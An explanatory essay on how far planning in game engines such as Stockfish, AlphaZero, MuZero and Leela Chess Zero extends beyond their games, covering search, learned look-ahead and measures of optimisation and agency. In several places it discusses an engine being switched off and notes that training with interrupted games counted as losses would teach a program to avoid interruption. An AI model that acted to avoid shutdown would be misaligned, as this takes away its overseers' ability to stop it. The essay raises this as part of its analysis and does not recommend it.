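# How far planning in narrow game-playing systems extends beyond their domain

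## What is a narrow game-playing system, and what does it mean to say that it plans?

A chess engine is a computer program that plays chess, and the strongest engines beat every human player. Suppose one of them, running on a desktop computer, finds a winning line forty moves long. It has compared the opponent's possible replies along the way, and none saves the game. But the engine has no representation of the computer's power plug, so its calculation doesn't include the possibility that somebody pulls the plug at move twelve and stops it from finishing the line.

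Engines like this are narrow because people built or trained them to play one game, or a fixed list of games. A narrow system can still be strong at its task. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades AI systems separately on performance and generality. It gives Stockfish and AlphaZero its top performance grade, for systems that outperform all humans, and places both among systems with a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks". According to *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, even the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall.

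Four programs come up often in discussions of this subject. Deep Blue is the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in New York in 1997. Plaat recounts the match in *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing programs. Stockfish is an open-source chess engine that won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship, a tournament between programs. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. It played a hundred games against Stockfish without losing, according to Silver, Hubert and colleagues in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). MuZero, a later DeepMind program, matched AlphaZero at those three games while learning for itself how the games work. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues also trained it on 57 Atari video games, as they report in *Mastering Atari,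 Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019).

### What a domain consists of

It's easy to say that an engine plans "only about chess". To make that precise, one has to say what chess consists of. A domain has four parts:

- a set of states *S*, the situations that can arise;
- a set of actions *A*, the choices open in those situations;
- a transition rule *T*, which takes a state and an action and gives the next state, *s′* = *T*(*s*, *a*);
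- an objective *R*, which assigns a number to results.

This is a simple version of the Markov decision process, the standard formalism in reinforcement learning (the training of programs by reward). In chess, *T* gives exactly one next state, while in many domains it gives only the probabilities of possible next states.

AlphaZero can illustrate the four parts because Silver and colleagues published its encoding. A chess state includes the positions of the pieces and other facts that determine the legal moves, such as whose turn it is and whether a king may still castle. AlphaZero's neural network receives the state as 119 grids of numbers, each eight squares by eight. Fourteen grids describe one position: one for each of the player's six types of piece, six for the opponent's and two for repetitions. The input covers the last eight positions, which take up 112 grids. The remaining seven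 hold the player's colour, the move count, both sides' castling rights and the number of moves without progress. No grid represents anything outside the game, such as the opponent's rating or the computer's power cable.

The actions are just as explicit. For each of the 64 starting squares, the network has 73 kinds of move: 56 along straight lines and diagonals (up to seven squares in eight directions), eight knight moves, and nine ways to promote a pawn to a piece other than a queen. That makes 4,672 possible moves, none of which represents an action outside the game, such as speaking to the opponent. Most of them are illegal in any given position, and the program sets their probability to zero.

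The transition rule is the rules of the game, which AlphaZero's developers supplied as a perfect simulator. It applies to both players' moves, although the engine chooses only its own. The objective is the result of the game, scored as −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win, no matter how elegant the play was.

Two people playing a game in a room can do much more than the game's rules describe. *real is rich*, a short entry on why the limits of real problems are hard to define, lists some of the other ways to win: annoy the opponent, drug him, bribe the referees, or switch the pieces when he isn't looking. None of these actions is in *A*, and *T* doesn't specify their consequences. A companion entry, *rich domain*, places "logical chess", the game as pure rules, near the simple end of a spectrum that runs up to the Internet and the real world. It defines a rich domain partly as one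 whose known mechanics give no easy way to prove that some event can't happen. Logical chess does allow such proofs. For example, no series of legal moves can take a bishop from a light square to a dark one.

### Four limits that people run together

The phrase "it only knows chess" covers four limits that together make up the domain boundary: what a system can represent, what it observes, what it can do, and what counts toward its score. In a chess engine, all four coincide, so they look like a single limit. They are easier to tell apart in a general learner, a system that can acquire models and skills for domains nobody specifically built it for.

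| Limit | Chess engine (AlphaZero) | General learner (a large language model with tools) |
|---|---|---|
| What it can represent | Chess positions, as 119 grids of numbers | A very wide range of things that text, images or code can describe, including chess positions and power cables |
| What it observes | The current position and the seven before it | Whatever text, screenshots or files reach it |
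| What it can do | Pick one of 4,672 encoded moves | Write text and code; operate other software where somebody has connected it |
| What counts toward its score | Loss, draw or win | Many objectives in training; afterwards, the task that a user sets or that the system has to infer |

Letting a system observe more is of little use unless its other limits expand too. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that a self-driving car could not submit a valid chess move even if a chessboard were held in front of its camera. Light from the board would reach the sensor, but the car has no representation of a chess position and no channel for playing a move. Planning depends on representing positions that the system never observes, and a chess engine does this by generating enormous numbers of them in its own calculations.

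What a system can do depends partly on its surroundings. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat an agent's causal power as a product of how much control it has within its environment and how much that environment matters to human life. They distinguish simulated environments, physical ones, and "mediated" ones, where the system affects the world only through people who act on its output. They give the same middling grade to an agent with comprehensive control of a simulation and to one with constrained powers in a physical space. An engine playing on a screen acts in a simulation. Once a person copies its moves onto a wooden board, the environment looks more like a mediated one, although the program is unchanged. With a robot arm attached, the engine can knock over a glass of water, but it still can't represent the glass.

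If somebody widened the other three limits on AlphaZero and left its objective alone, the objective would not confine the system to the board. A win that comes from bribing an opponent to resign is worth the same +1 as any other win. AlphaZero does not use bribery because it has no action for offering money and no state in which an opponent has accepted it.

General learners also have limits. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ARC-AGI-3, which tests general models such as GPT-6 Astra on unfamiliar interactive games without instructions in words. The model has to discover how each game works, what the goal is and how to act, which no chess engine can do. The survey also reports results from four game benchmarks in which the game did not pause while the model computed its answer. Under that condition, the average score of another general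 model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell by 34.5 points to 17.6, which suggests that a model may represent a game well and still act too slowly to play it.

### Planning and steering

Planning means choosing actions by predicting and comparing where they lead. A planner makes these predictions with a forward model, *T*, which gives the state that follows from a state and an action. The simplest planner, in state *s*, computes *T*(*s*, *a*) for every legal action *a*, gives each resulting state a value *v*, and picks the action for which *v*(*T*(*s*, *a*)) is highest. A real engine looks many moves further ahead and accounts for an opponent who picks moves to lower that value. Plaat describes the classic design as combining a search function, which simulates looking ahead, with an evaluation function, which turns a position into a number. Alan Turing proposed this design in a 1952 paper, and Deep Blue used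 it in 1997.

People can write the forward model by hand, or a program can learn it. According to Schrittwieser and colleagues, AlphaZero's look-ahead uses the supplied rules to work out the next position, list the legal moves, and recognise that a game is over. MuZero replaces all three uses with a neural network. It turns the observed board into a "hidden state", a block of numbers, and then computes a new hidden state for each imagined move. Training only requires these numbers to support good predictions of the move probabilities a search would arrive at, the eventual result, and any immediate reward, so they need not match the real board. The real game still supplies the legal moves for the current position, but not for imagined ones.

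A learned model loosens the domain boundary in one sense. No programmer has fixed what it represents, so the same method works where nobody can write down the rules. But MuZero's chess model learns from chess positions, moves and results, so its observations, actions and score are still limited to chess.

Strong play doesn't always involve planning. When Schrittwieser and colleagues cut MuZero's look-ahead in Atari games to a single simulation, so that the program took the move its network rated most promising, it still performed well. They suggest that training had already given the network the benefits of search. In that setting the program acts on a trained response, so it may not be accurate to say that it compares possible futures.

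Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide the work of intelligence into prediction and steering in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Prediction is anticipating what one will observe, and steering is bringing about some outcomes rather than others. Good predictors tend to converge because their predictions are checked against the same reality, but two equally good steerers can pursue opposite outcomes.

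An engine does much of its predicting with a forward model, and its objective determines which outcomes it steers toward. Steering here means making outcomes that rank high on an objective more likely than they would otherwise be. Yudkowsky and Soares use Stockfish as an example of steering in a narrow domain. They say that whatever clever moves a human tries, the game ends in checkmate, "short of turning Stockfish off". Turning the program off is not a chess move, so a human who does it is acting outside the domain in which Stockfish is the better player.

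### Training a system and running it

"AlphaZero tries to win" can describe two different processes. One of them made the program. The other happens when it plays.

Training began with a network whose parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, were random. For chess, Silver and colleagues had the program play 44 million games against itself in about nine hours, using 5,000 of Google's specialised processors to generate games and 64 more to adjust the network. The program chose each move after a short search of 800 simulated continuations. After each game, the training procedure changed the parameters to shrink the squared gap (*z* − *v*)² between the result *z* and the network's forecast *v*. It also pulled the network's move probabilities toward those the search had produced. Planning was therefore part of training, because the network learned from searches that improved on its own guesses.

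AlphaZero's parameters stayed fixed during its match against Stockfish, so winning or losing a game didn't change the network. It ran on a single machine with four processors, had a minute per move, and examined about 80,000 positions a second. Training uses the objective to adjust the parameters based on the results of games, whereas during a match the program uses it to rank moves, by forecasting the result or, wherever the search reaches the end of a game, by the result itself.

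The 2016 version of Stockfish that AlphaZero faced had much less of a training phase. Its developers wrote the features that mattered in a position, such as king safety and pawn structure, and set their weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. People had spent years doing for Stockfish much of what self-play did for AlphaZero, but both programs ended up planning over the same domain.

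### Three ways to reach beyond a domain

Whether an engine's planning extends beyond its game is really three questions.

**Do its plans reach outside the game?** They do if the program's look-ahead ever includes anything beyond the board, such as the machine's power supply, the opponent's nerves, or the person who could switch the machine off. The question covers what the program represents and compares, and whether more computing power would change that.

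An engine that plans only moves in its own game might still have learned something useful outside it. Silver and colleagues used one algorithm, AlphaZero, for chess, shogi and Go, but they trained a separate copy for each game. Their experiment shows that the method works for all three games, but not whether training a network on chess would help it play Go.

A narrow game-playing system can affect the world outside its game without planning to. In 2016 AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest human Go players, and Plaat notes that human players now study its games and take inspiration from its unusual moves. AlphaGo did not plan this influence, because its search covered only Go positions.

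## How does a game engine find its moves?

Stockfish, AlphaZero and MuZero all choose moves by building a tree. The root is the current position, each branch is a move, and each node represents the position a move leads to. Chess has too many lines of play for any program to build the whole tree, so an engine needs a way to choose which branches to follow, a way to score the positions where it stops searching, and a forward model to get from one node to the next.

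### Stockfish: minimax with pruning

Minimax search assumes that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the engine. For example, in a two-ply search (a ply is one move by one player) where White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, the program scores the nine resulting positions from White's side, in units of roughly one pawn.

| White's move | After Black's first reply | After the second | After the third | Lowest |
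|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.3 | +0.8 | +1.1 | +0.3 |
| B | −0.5 | +2.0 | +0.9 | −0.5 |
| C | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.7 | +0.4 |

Black will pick the lowest number in whichever row White chooses, so the three moves are worth +0.3, −0.5 and +0.4, and White plays C. Move B could lead to White's best position in the table, at +2.0, but Black has no reason to allow it. A deeper search repeats this step. The value *V*(*s*) of a position *s* is the highest *V*(*T*(*s*, *a*)) over all moves *a* when it is the engine's turn, and the lowest when it is the opponent's. An evaluation function supplies the values of the positions where the search stops.

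Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer but scores fewer positions. Once the program has finished row A, White is sure of +0.3. The first reply to B gives −0.5, so B can't be worth more than −0.5 whatever the other two replies lead to, and the program skips them. It scores seven positions instead of nine. If it had started with C, it could have rejected A and B after one reply each, scoring only five positions. The saving grows quickly with depth. With *b* moves in every position and an even number of plies *d*, a perfect move order cuts the count from *b*<sup>*d*</sup> to 2*b*<sup>*d*/2</sup> − 1. For 30 moves and eight plies, the count drops from about 656 billion to 1.6 million.

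The best order in which to search moves isn't known in advance, so much of Stockfish's code goes into estimating it. Silver and colleagues describe the 2016 version, which ran a shallow search first and used the result to order moves for a deeper one. It also kept a table of positions to reuse its work when two sequences of moves led to the same position. It searched further along promising lines, such as those with checks, and less far along unpromising ones. Unlike alpha-beta pruning alone, some of its shortcuts can introduce errors. One assumes that making a move is always better than passing, which is false in certain endgames, so the program used simple tests to avoid the shortcut there.

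Another problem arises when the search stops in the middle of an exchange. If White's queen has just taken a pawn and Black can take the queen, White is still a pawn ahead on a count of the pieces. Stockfish therefore runs a small extra search through the captures until the position is quiet, and only then evaluates it.

A neural network has since replaced the hand-chosen features of the 2016 evaluation. Stockfish 16.1 removed the last handcrafted evaluation, according to its release notes. The network is small, and one move changes only a few of its inputs, so the program can update most of the first layer's result instead of recomputing it. This efficiency matters because the program can search over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware, according to the release notes for Stockfish 18.

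The current version in 2026 is Stockfish 19. Its developers trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. Part of what Stockfish learns therefore comes indirectly from self-play. The developers report a gain over version 18 of up to 44 points on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength. A 44-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 56%. They also say that Stockfish consistently takes first place in engine championships.

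Each node of Stockfish's search is an exact chess position, together with the depth left to search and the scores each side can already be sure of. Programmers wrote the rules of chess into the code. If version 19 receives an invalid position, it prints an error message and shuts down.

### AlphaZero: a network that guides the search

AlphaZero's network takes a position *s* and computes (**p**, *v*) = *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*), where θ are the network's parameters. The list **p** contains a probability for each move, which is a first guess about which moves are worth searching. The number *v* is a forecast of the result, from −1 to +1.

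The program combines these in a Monte Carlo tree search. The name goes back to older programs that evaluated a position by playing random games from it, but AlphaZero uses the network's forecast instead. It grows the tree through a series of simulations, each of which has three steps:

1. Start at the root and follow moves down the tree, using a selection rule at each node.
2. On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, add it and run the network on it.
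3. Carry the forecast *v* back up the path and update the average value of every move along it, reversing the sign at each level because a good position for one player is a bad one for the other.

The selection rule gives each move the score

*Q* + *c* · *P* · √(total visits) / (1 + *N*)

and follows the move with the highest. *Q* is the average forecast from earlier simulations that went through the move, *P* is the network's probability for it, and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. The constant *c* sets how much weight the second term gets. That term is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely visited, and it shrinks as *N* grows.

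Suppose that *c* = 1.5 and the search has made 100 visits from the root, so that the square root is 10.

| Move | *Q* | *P* | *N* | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.6 | 80 | 9 / 81 = 0.111 | 0.211 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.3 | 19 | 4.5 / 20 = 0.225 | 0.275 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.5 / 2 = 0.750 | 0.750 |

The program searches C next, although C has the lowest average and the network gave it the lowest probability. One visit is too little to rule a move out. If the next two visits to C both return a poor forecast of −0.4, its average falls to −0.27 and its score to 0.112. The search then turns to B, which now scores 0.277. When the simulations run out, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits, which in this example is A. (In the version of the rule that Schrittwieser and colleagues give for MuZero, *c* isn't quite constant. It rises slowly with the number of visits and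 is about 1.255 after 100.)

AlphaZero's search handles errors differently from minimax. A neural network sometimes misjudges a position badly, and minimax can carry that single error up to the root because it selects extreme values. AlphaZero averages over all the positions it has evaluated below a move, so Silver and colleagues argue that its errors tend to cancel out. In the 2017 match between the two engines, Stockfish searched 70 million positions a second, nearly 900 times as many as AlphaZero, and still lost. Silver and colleagues took this as a reason to doubt the common belief that alpha-beta search was inherently better for chess. But Stockfish's later history suggests that its evaluation was a large part of the problem, since the engine kept alpha-beta search, replaced the evaluation with a neural network, and now leads the field, according to its developers.

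In the example above, the network gave the three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the search divided its visits 80, 19 and 1. Training pushes the first set of numbers toward the second. The full quantity that it minimises is

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + λ‖θ‖²

where *z* is the actual result of the game, **π** is the list of visit shares, and λ is a small weight on a term that discourages large parameters. The middle term is smallest when **p** equals **π**. In the example it starts at 0.660 and would fall to 0.540 if the network learned the visit shares exactly. The improved network then guides better searches, which provide better targets for the next round.

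Self-play could get stuck if the program always repeated the same few moves. During training, AlphaZero therefore picks moves in proportion to how often its search visited them, instead of always taking the most visited one. It also adds random noise to the network's move probabilities at the root of the search. Silver and colleagues found that, in chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training.

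Each node in AlphaZero's tree is a real board position, which the developers' simulator of the rules computes, and each legal move from that position has its own *N*, *Q* and *P*. None of this is specific to chess. DeepMind later used the same kind of search in AlphaTensor, a program that looks for faster ways to multiply matrices.

### MuZero: the same search over a learned model

MuZero keeps AlphaZero's search almost unchanged and replaces the simulator with a network. Schrittwieser and colleagues divide its model into three functions:

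- *h* turns the observations so far (board positions, or frames of a video game) into a hidden state *s*⁰.
- *g* takes a hidden state and an imagined action, and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward.
- *f* takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does.

To look three moves ahead, the program applies *h* once and *g* three times. It never computes what the board would look like. Each node in its search tree is a hidden state, and for each action from that node the program stores the visit count, average value, probability, predicted reward and next hidden state.

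MuZero trains on stretches of games it has already played. It computes the hidden state at the start of a stretch, then runs *g* forward five steps using the actions it actually took. At each step, it compares the predicted move probabilities with the search's visit shares at that point, the predicted value with the result that followed, and the predicted reward with the one received. It then adjusts all three functions together to reduce the errors. In video games, where an episode can last half an hour, the value target instead combines the next few rewards with the search's estimate of what comes after them.

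MuZero learns its forward model only from the observations, actions and rewards of the game it is given. The game's rules still determine the next observation and the score. MuZero has no list of legal moves for the positions it imagines, but Schrittwieser and colleagues found that the network quickly learns to give almost no probability to actions that never occur in its training games. The search can continue past checkmate, so the network is trained to keep predicting the same value after a game has ended.

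More search helps only as far as the engine's model of the game is accurate. In Go, the errors of MuZero's learned model built up surprisingly little over long searches. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero with searches of about a tenth of a second, then gave it up to ten seconds per move, and it kept pace with AlphaZero, which used a perfect simulator. In the Atari games, extra search helped only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulations per move. The researchers suspect that the model was less accurate there.

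### Looking ahead without a search

MuZero played Atari games well even without search, when it used its network's top-ranked move. A network used this way might rely on a huge stock of patterns, or it might have learned to look ahead internally, during the single pass that turns a position into a move. Both can produce the same moves, so researchers have had to examine the networks' activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output.

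In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off Leela Chess Zero's tree search and studied only the network that proposes moves. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and without search it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess. It is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and it keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what information the network stores at each square.

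To test whether the chess network Leela looks ahead, researchers needed positions where recognizing patterns would probably not be enough. From 900,000 puzzles they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the first move, even though that move is to g6.

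The researchers tested this by swapping activations. They made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that ruined the solution but hardly affected the weaker network's choice. Then they copied the activations for a single square from the changed position into the network's processing of the original. In a middle layer, doing this for the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) had an effect large enough to lower the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Among squares with no such role in the solution, the most influential one in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

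They also found a component that carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first, through one of roughly 1.5 million such numbers in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this number alone to zero lowered the probability the network gave the correct move from 50% to 18% or lower. Finally, they trained a simple classifier to read the third move from the activations. It correctly identified the move's destination square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of classifier trained on a network with random parameters.

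This is strong evidence that Leela's network represents a future move and uses it, but weaker evidence of planning, because Jenner and colleagues looked at a single line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several. They also picked puzzles where looking ahead was especially likely to be useful. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that the same network considers alternative sequences of moves. It could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, although this varied greatly between positions.

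A network can also look ahead correctly and then play something else. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off, after each layer, the move Leela's network would have chosen if processing had stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, an earlier layer had the right move but the final output did not. The same selection method gave 23,601 puzzles the network solved, so forgetting isn't rare among hard positions. When they repeated Jenner and colleagues' three tests on the forgotten puzzles, they found much the same signs of look-ahead as in the solved ones.

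A learned preference for safe play seems to override the solution. In a broader set of puzzles, 57% of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones. To test this explanation, Sandmann and colleagues altered the network's activations to weaken its preference for safety, which recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In 97% of cases, the network gave a higher chance of winning to the position after the correct move than to the position after the move it picked. A search that compared those two positions would have corrected the mistake, which helps to explain why engines still combine search with networks that can look ahead by themselves.

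Leela's network learned from the results of tree searches, so perhaps it isn't surprising that it picked up something similar. The results in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) are more striking because the network learned the puzzle game Sokoban from reward alone, with no forward model and no tree search in its training. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small walled grid and onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible. The network's design does give it several rounds of internal computation before each move, and agents of this kind outperform MuZero at Sokoban.

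Bush and colleagues count this as planning only if the agent forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They first trained simple classifiers to predict whether the agent would later step onto each square of the grid, whether it would later push a box off that square, and the direction of each move. The classifiers did far better with the network's activations than with the visible board. Together, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

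The researchers could watch these routes develop, some forward from a box and others backward from a target. When a direct route turned out to be blocked, the network often replaced it with a longer one. In another test, they made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. Over those rounds, the routes came closer to what the agent later did.

Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent acted on these routes by building levels with a short solution and a long one, then changing the activations to encode the long one. They used 200 levels for the agent's own path and 200 for the path of a box. Changes to the last layer made the agent take the long way in 98.8% of the agent-path levels and 80.6% of the box-path levels, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random changes of the same size. In the first layer, changes to box routes worked 56.2% of the time,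 compared with 31.5% for random ones. The evidence that the agent evaluates plans is weaker, since it comes mainly from examples in which the network drops a bad route.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. In 59 of them, a high number on a square means roughly that a box or the agent will leave that square in a certain direction. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. The number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of the 59 still reduced the share by 41.3%.

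The network extends a planned route one step at a time, using fixed patterns of weights that take a high number on one square and raise the number on the next. These patterns encode how each push changes a box's position, so they amount to part of a forward model, though nobody programmed one or explicitly trained the network to have one. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which travel back along a route and erase its last few steps until another route can take over. Taufeeque and colleagues used their understanding of this mechanism to get a network trained only on 10 × 10 boards to solve a level on a 40 × 40 board, by multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4.

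A network that learns to plan this way could in principle represent things that no programmer had in mind. Taufeeque and colleagues labeled 75 of this network's 96 channels, and every label refers to something on the grid, such as the route of a box, the agent's next step or the position of a target. They found no clear pattern in the other 21.

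## What does a game engine steer, and how can that be measured?

An engine's search matters only if it changes how games end. A measure of steering therefore has to account for how good an outcome was and how likely it was without the engine. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed a formula that accounts for both.

### Counting in bits

Rank all the possible outcomes from best to worst and find the one that came about. Count how many rank at least as high, divide by the total number of outcomes, and take the negative logarithm to base 2:

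bits = −log<sub>2</sub>(outcomes at least as good as the one achieved / all outcomes)

The second-best of eight outcomes is worth 2 bits, because 2/8 of the outcomes are at least that good. Each additional bit halves that share.

Suppose a chess position has 32 legal moves and only one of them wins. An engine that finds it has picked out 1/32 of the possibilities, which is 5 bits. A game with forty such choices has 32<sup>40</sup> = 2<sup>200</sup> possible sequences, and if only one of them wins, an engine that finds it has achieved 200 bits. That is the maximum for forty choices of this size. Real games have more winning sequences, so their figures are lower. If two of the 32 moves won at every turn, the figure would be 160 bits. If only one move were right each time but the engine could recover from any single mistake, 1 + 40 × 31 = 1,241 sequences would win, and the figure would be about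 190 bits.

Counting every sequence once amounts to assuming that, without the engine, someone would have picked moves at random. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the count with a default probability, which is the chance of doing at least this well if nobody acted or if someone took a default action. The result depends heavily on the choice of default, as some invented probabilities for a single win show.

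| Who would have played instead of the engine | Chance of a win | Bits for the engine's win |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody picking random moves, with one winning sequence of forty | 1 in 2<sup>200</sup> | 200 |
| A club player, against a grandmaster | 1 in 1,024 | 10 |
| Another engine, exactly as strong as the opponent | 1 in 2 | 1 |

The figure also depends on which outcomes one counts. If a win, a draw and a loss each count as one outcome, every win is one of three and worth about 1.6 bits. If quick wins rank above slow ones, a quick win is worth more bits than a slow one, although AlphaZero's objective scores both as +1. And because the formula uses only the ranking, a draw is worth the same number of bits whether it is almost as good as a win or barely better than a loss.

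So there is no single number of bits that a chess engine exerts. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that choosing the right default is basically the entire problem, since it already requires knowing which results are hard to reach. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that the measure mostly reflects the size of the problem space and ignores how many attempts the optimiser needed. AlphaZero and the 2016 Stockfish would get equal credit for beating the same opponent, although Stockfish searched far more positions. Yudkowsky replied to a similar complaint that effort is a separate quantity.

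Like the measure's defenders, I think it is mistaken to worry that, by this measure, an engine would stop optimising once somebody understood its code well enough to predict its moves.

 The baseline describes what would happen with no engine at the board, so knowing the engine's moves in advance doesn't change the figure.

Yudkowsky also defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", rather than as bits of optimization in an arbitrary domain. Two hundred bits of optimization in chess imply nothing about how well a system optimizes in any other domain.

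### A variable that the engine's choices don't affect

Suppose that somebody unplugs the machine in 1 game of every 100, whatever moves the engine plays, and rank "the power stays on" above "the power goes off". A game in which the power stays on is then worth −log<sub>2</sub>(0.99), or about 0.014 bits. But a program that picked moves at random would average exactly the same over many games. Subtract one average from the other and the engine's choices contribute nothing on this variable. (The subtraction is necessary because the formula gives a small positive score even to luck.)

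The power supply still limits the engine's results. If the engine wins every game it finishes, and interrupted games don't count as wins, it wins 99 games in 100, and playing better chess can't raise that number. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* placed domains on a scale from fair roulette, where intelligence can't influence the result, through blackjack, where it helps slightly, to chess and Go. For a chess engine, the power supply belongs at the roulette end of that scale, because the engine can't influence whether the power stays on.

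The example assumes that the engine's moves make no difference to the power variable. If power cuts came at random times, an engine that won in thirty moves would go through fewer of them, on average, than one that took eighty. Its moves would then score a small fraction of a bit on that variable, even though its search doesn't consider electricity. Bits can therefore measure a system's influence on a variable without showing that the system aims at it.

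### What happens when somebody interferes

The formula describes a result after the fact, while Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) looks at how a system responds to disturbances along the way. Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of configurations, its basin of attraction, into a small set of target configurations, and keeps doing so when disturbed. One of his examples is a team building a house, who will put a wall back up the next day if somebody removes it during the night. A satellite in orbit doesn't meet the definition, because it has no tendency to return to its orbit after being pushed off it.

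An optimising system doesn't need a mind or a plan. A ball in a valley is one because it rolls back to the bottom after a push, though a barrier on the slope will stop it. If a robot lifts the ball over barriers, the system has the same target but withstands many more kinds of disturbance. Flint calls this ability to withstand disturbance robustness, and uses it where Yudkowsky's measure uses improbability.

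For a game of chess, the system includes the board, the computer and the opponent, and the targets are the positions in which the opponent's king is in checkmate. Flint calls a system dualistic if the part that optimises can be separated from the part it works on, and notes that such systems are often robust on one side and brittle on the other. If somebody rearranges the chess pieces between moves, Stockfish will search from the new position, but a few wrong numbers in the computer's memory may crash it. The system also has Flint's property of being easy to retarget, meaning that a tiny change gives it a different goal state. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* describes the destination of steering as a free parameter. In a chess engine, reversing the sign of the score can be enough to change that destination, because the same search would then look for ways to get its own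 king checkmated.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) points out that Flint's definition leaves open which part of the system is the agent. It proposes a causal test, by which an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water perfectly, but it fails the test because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

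Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it tries to go right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it tries to go left, with probability 0.3. If the experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, these two figures swap, so a mouse that has learned of the change tries to go left and passes the test.

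The experiment can also distinguish ends from means. The mouse would stop adapting to how slippery the ice was if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, so position matters only as a means of getting the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its behavior if its actions affected the world differently. A thermostat alone doesn't meet this definition, because it would keep switching on the attached device in a cold room even if somebody had replaced the heater with a cooler. The thermostat together with its design process does meet it, because the designers would have built the thermostat differently had they known about the swap. For most programs trained by reinforcement learning, Kenton and colleagues likewise count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, whose parameters are fixed.

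Engines that search are a more complicated case. If a programmer changes a rule in the forward model, the search can produce different moves without retraining, though how well the engine would then play is a question about transfer. If the world changes but the forward model doesn't, the engine keeps playing as before. The table applies both accounts to an engine whose parameters stay fixed.

| Disturbance | Does the game still tend toward a win? | Would the engine's policy adapt? |
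|---|---|---|
| The opponent finds a strong reply | Usually: the engine searches again from the new position | Yes: the search takes possible replies into account before they happen |
| The opponent moves a rook diagonally, which is illegal | Often, if the new position is valid; if it isn't, Stockfish 19 shuts down | No: the search doesn't guard against cheating, even by a regular cheat |
| The operator plays a different move from the one the engine chose | Often, if the substitute isn't a serious blunder | No: the search assumes that its moves reach the board |
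| Stalemate, normally a draw, now counts as a win for the side that causes it | Perhaps, but the engine will miss wins under the new rule unless somebody updates the program | Yes, if somebody updates the forward model and scoring; otherwise no |
| The power goes off | No | No: the forward model has no power supply |

Kenton and colleagues discuss a more general version of the operator's case, in which a human can override an agent's decisions. The agent's best policy then depends on how the overrides work. A player who knew that his assistant misplayed every knight move would avoid knight moves, but Stockfish would keep choosing them.

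The power cut shows the difference between an engine and its training most clearly. If moving a knight to f3 on a faulty electronic board tripped a fuse, Stockfish would still choose that move whenever its search ranked it first. But if a program were trained on such a board, and interrupted games counted as losses, training would push the program away from the move. The finished program would then avoid tripping the fuse, even though it had no representation of a fuse.

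The test's result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes in the causal model. Kenton and colleagues note that if the model leaves out the true objective but includes something that feeds into it, their procedure labels that variable as the objective. For example, if a model of chess included captured pieces but left out who won, the procedure would label capturing pieces as the engine's objective. So the test alone doesn't settle whether an engine has goals.

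### Odds games and blocked positions

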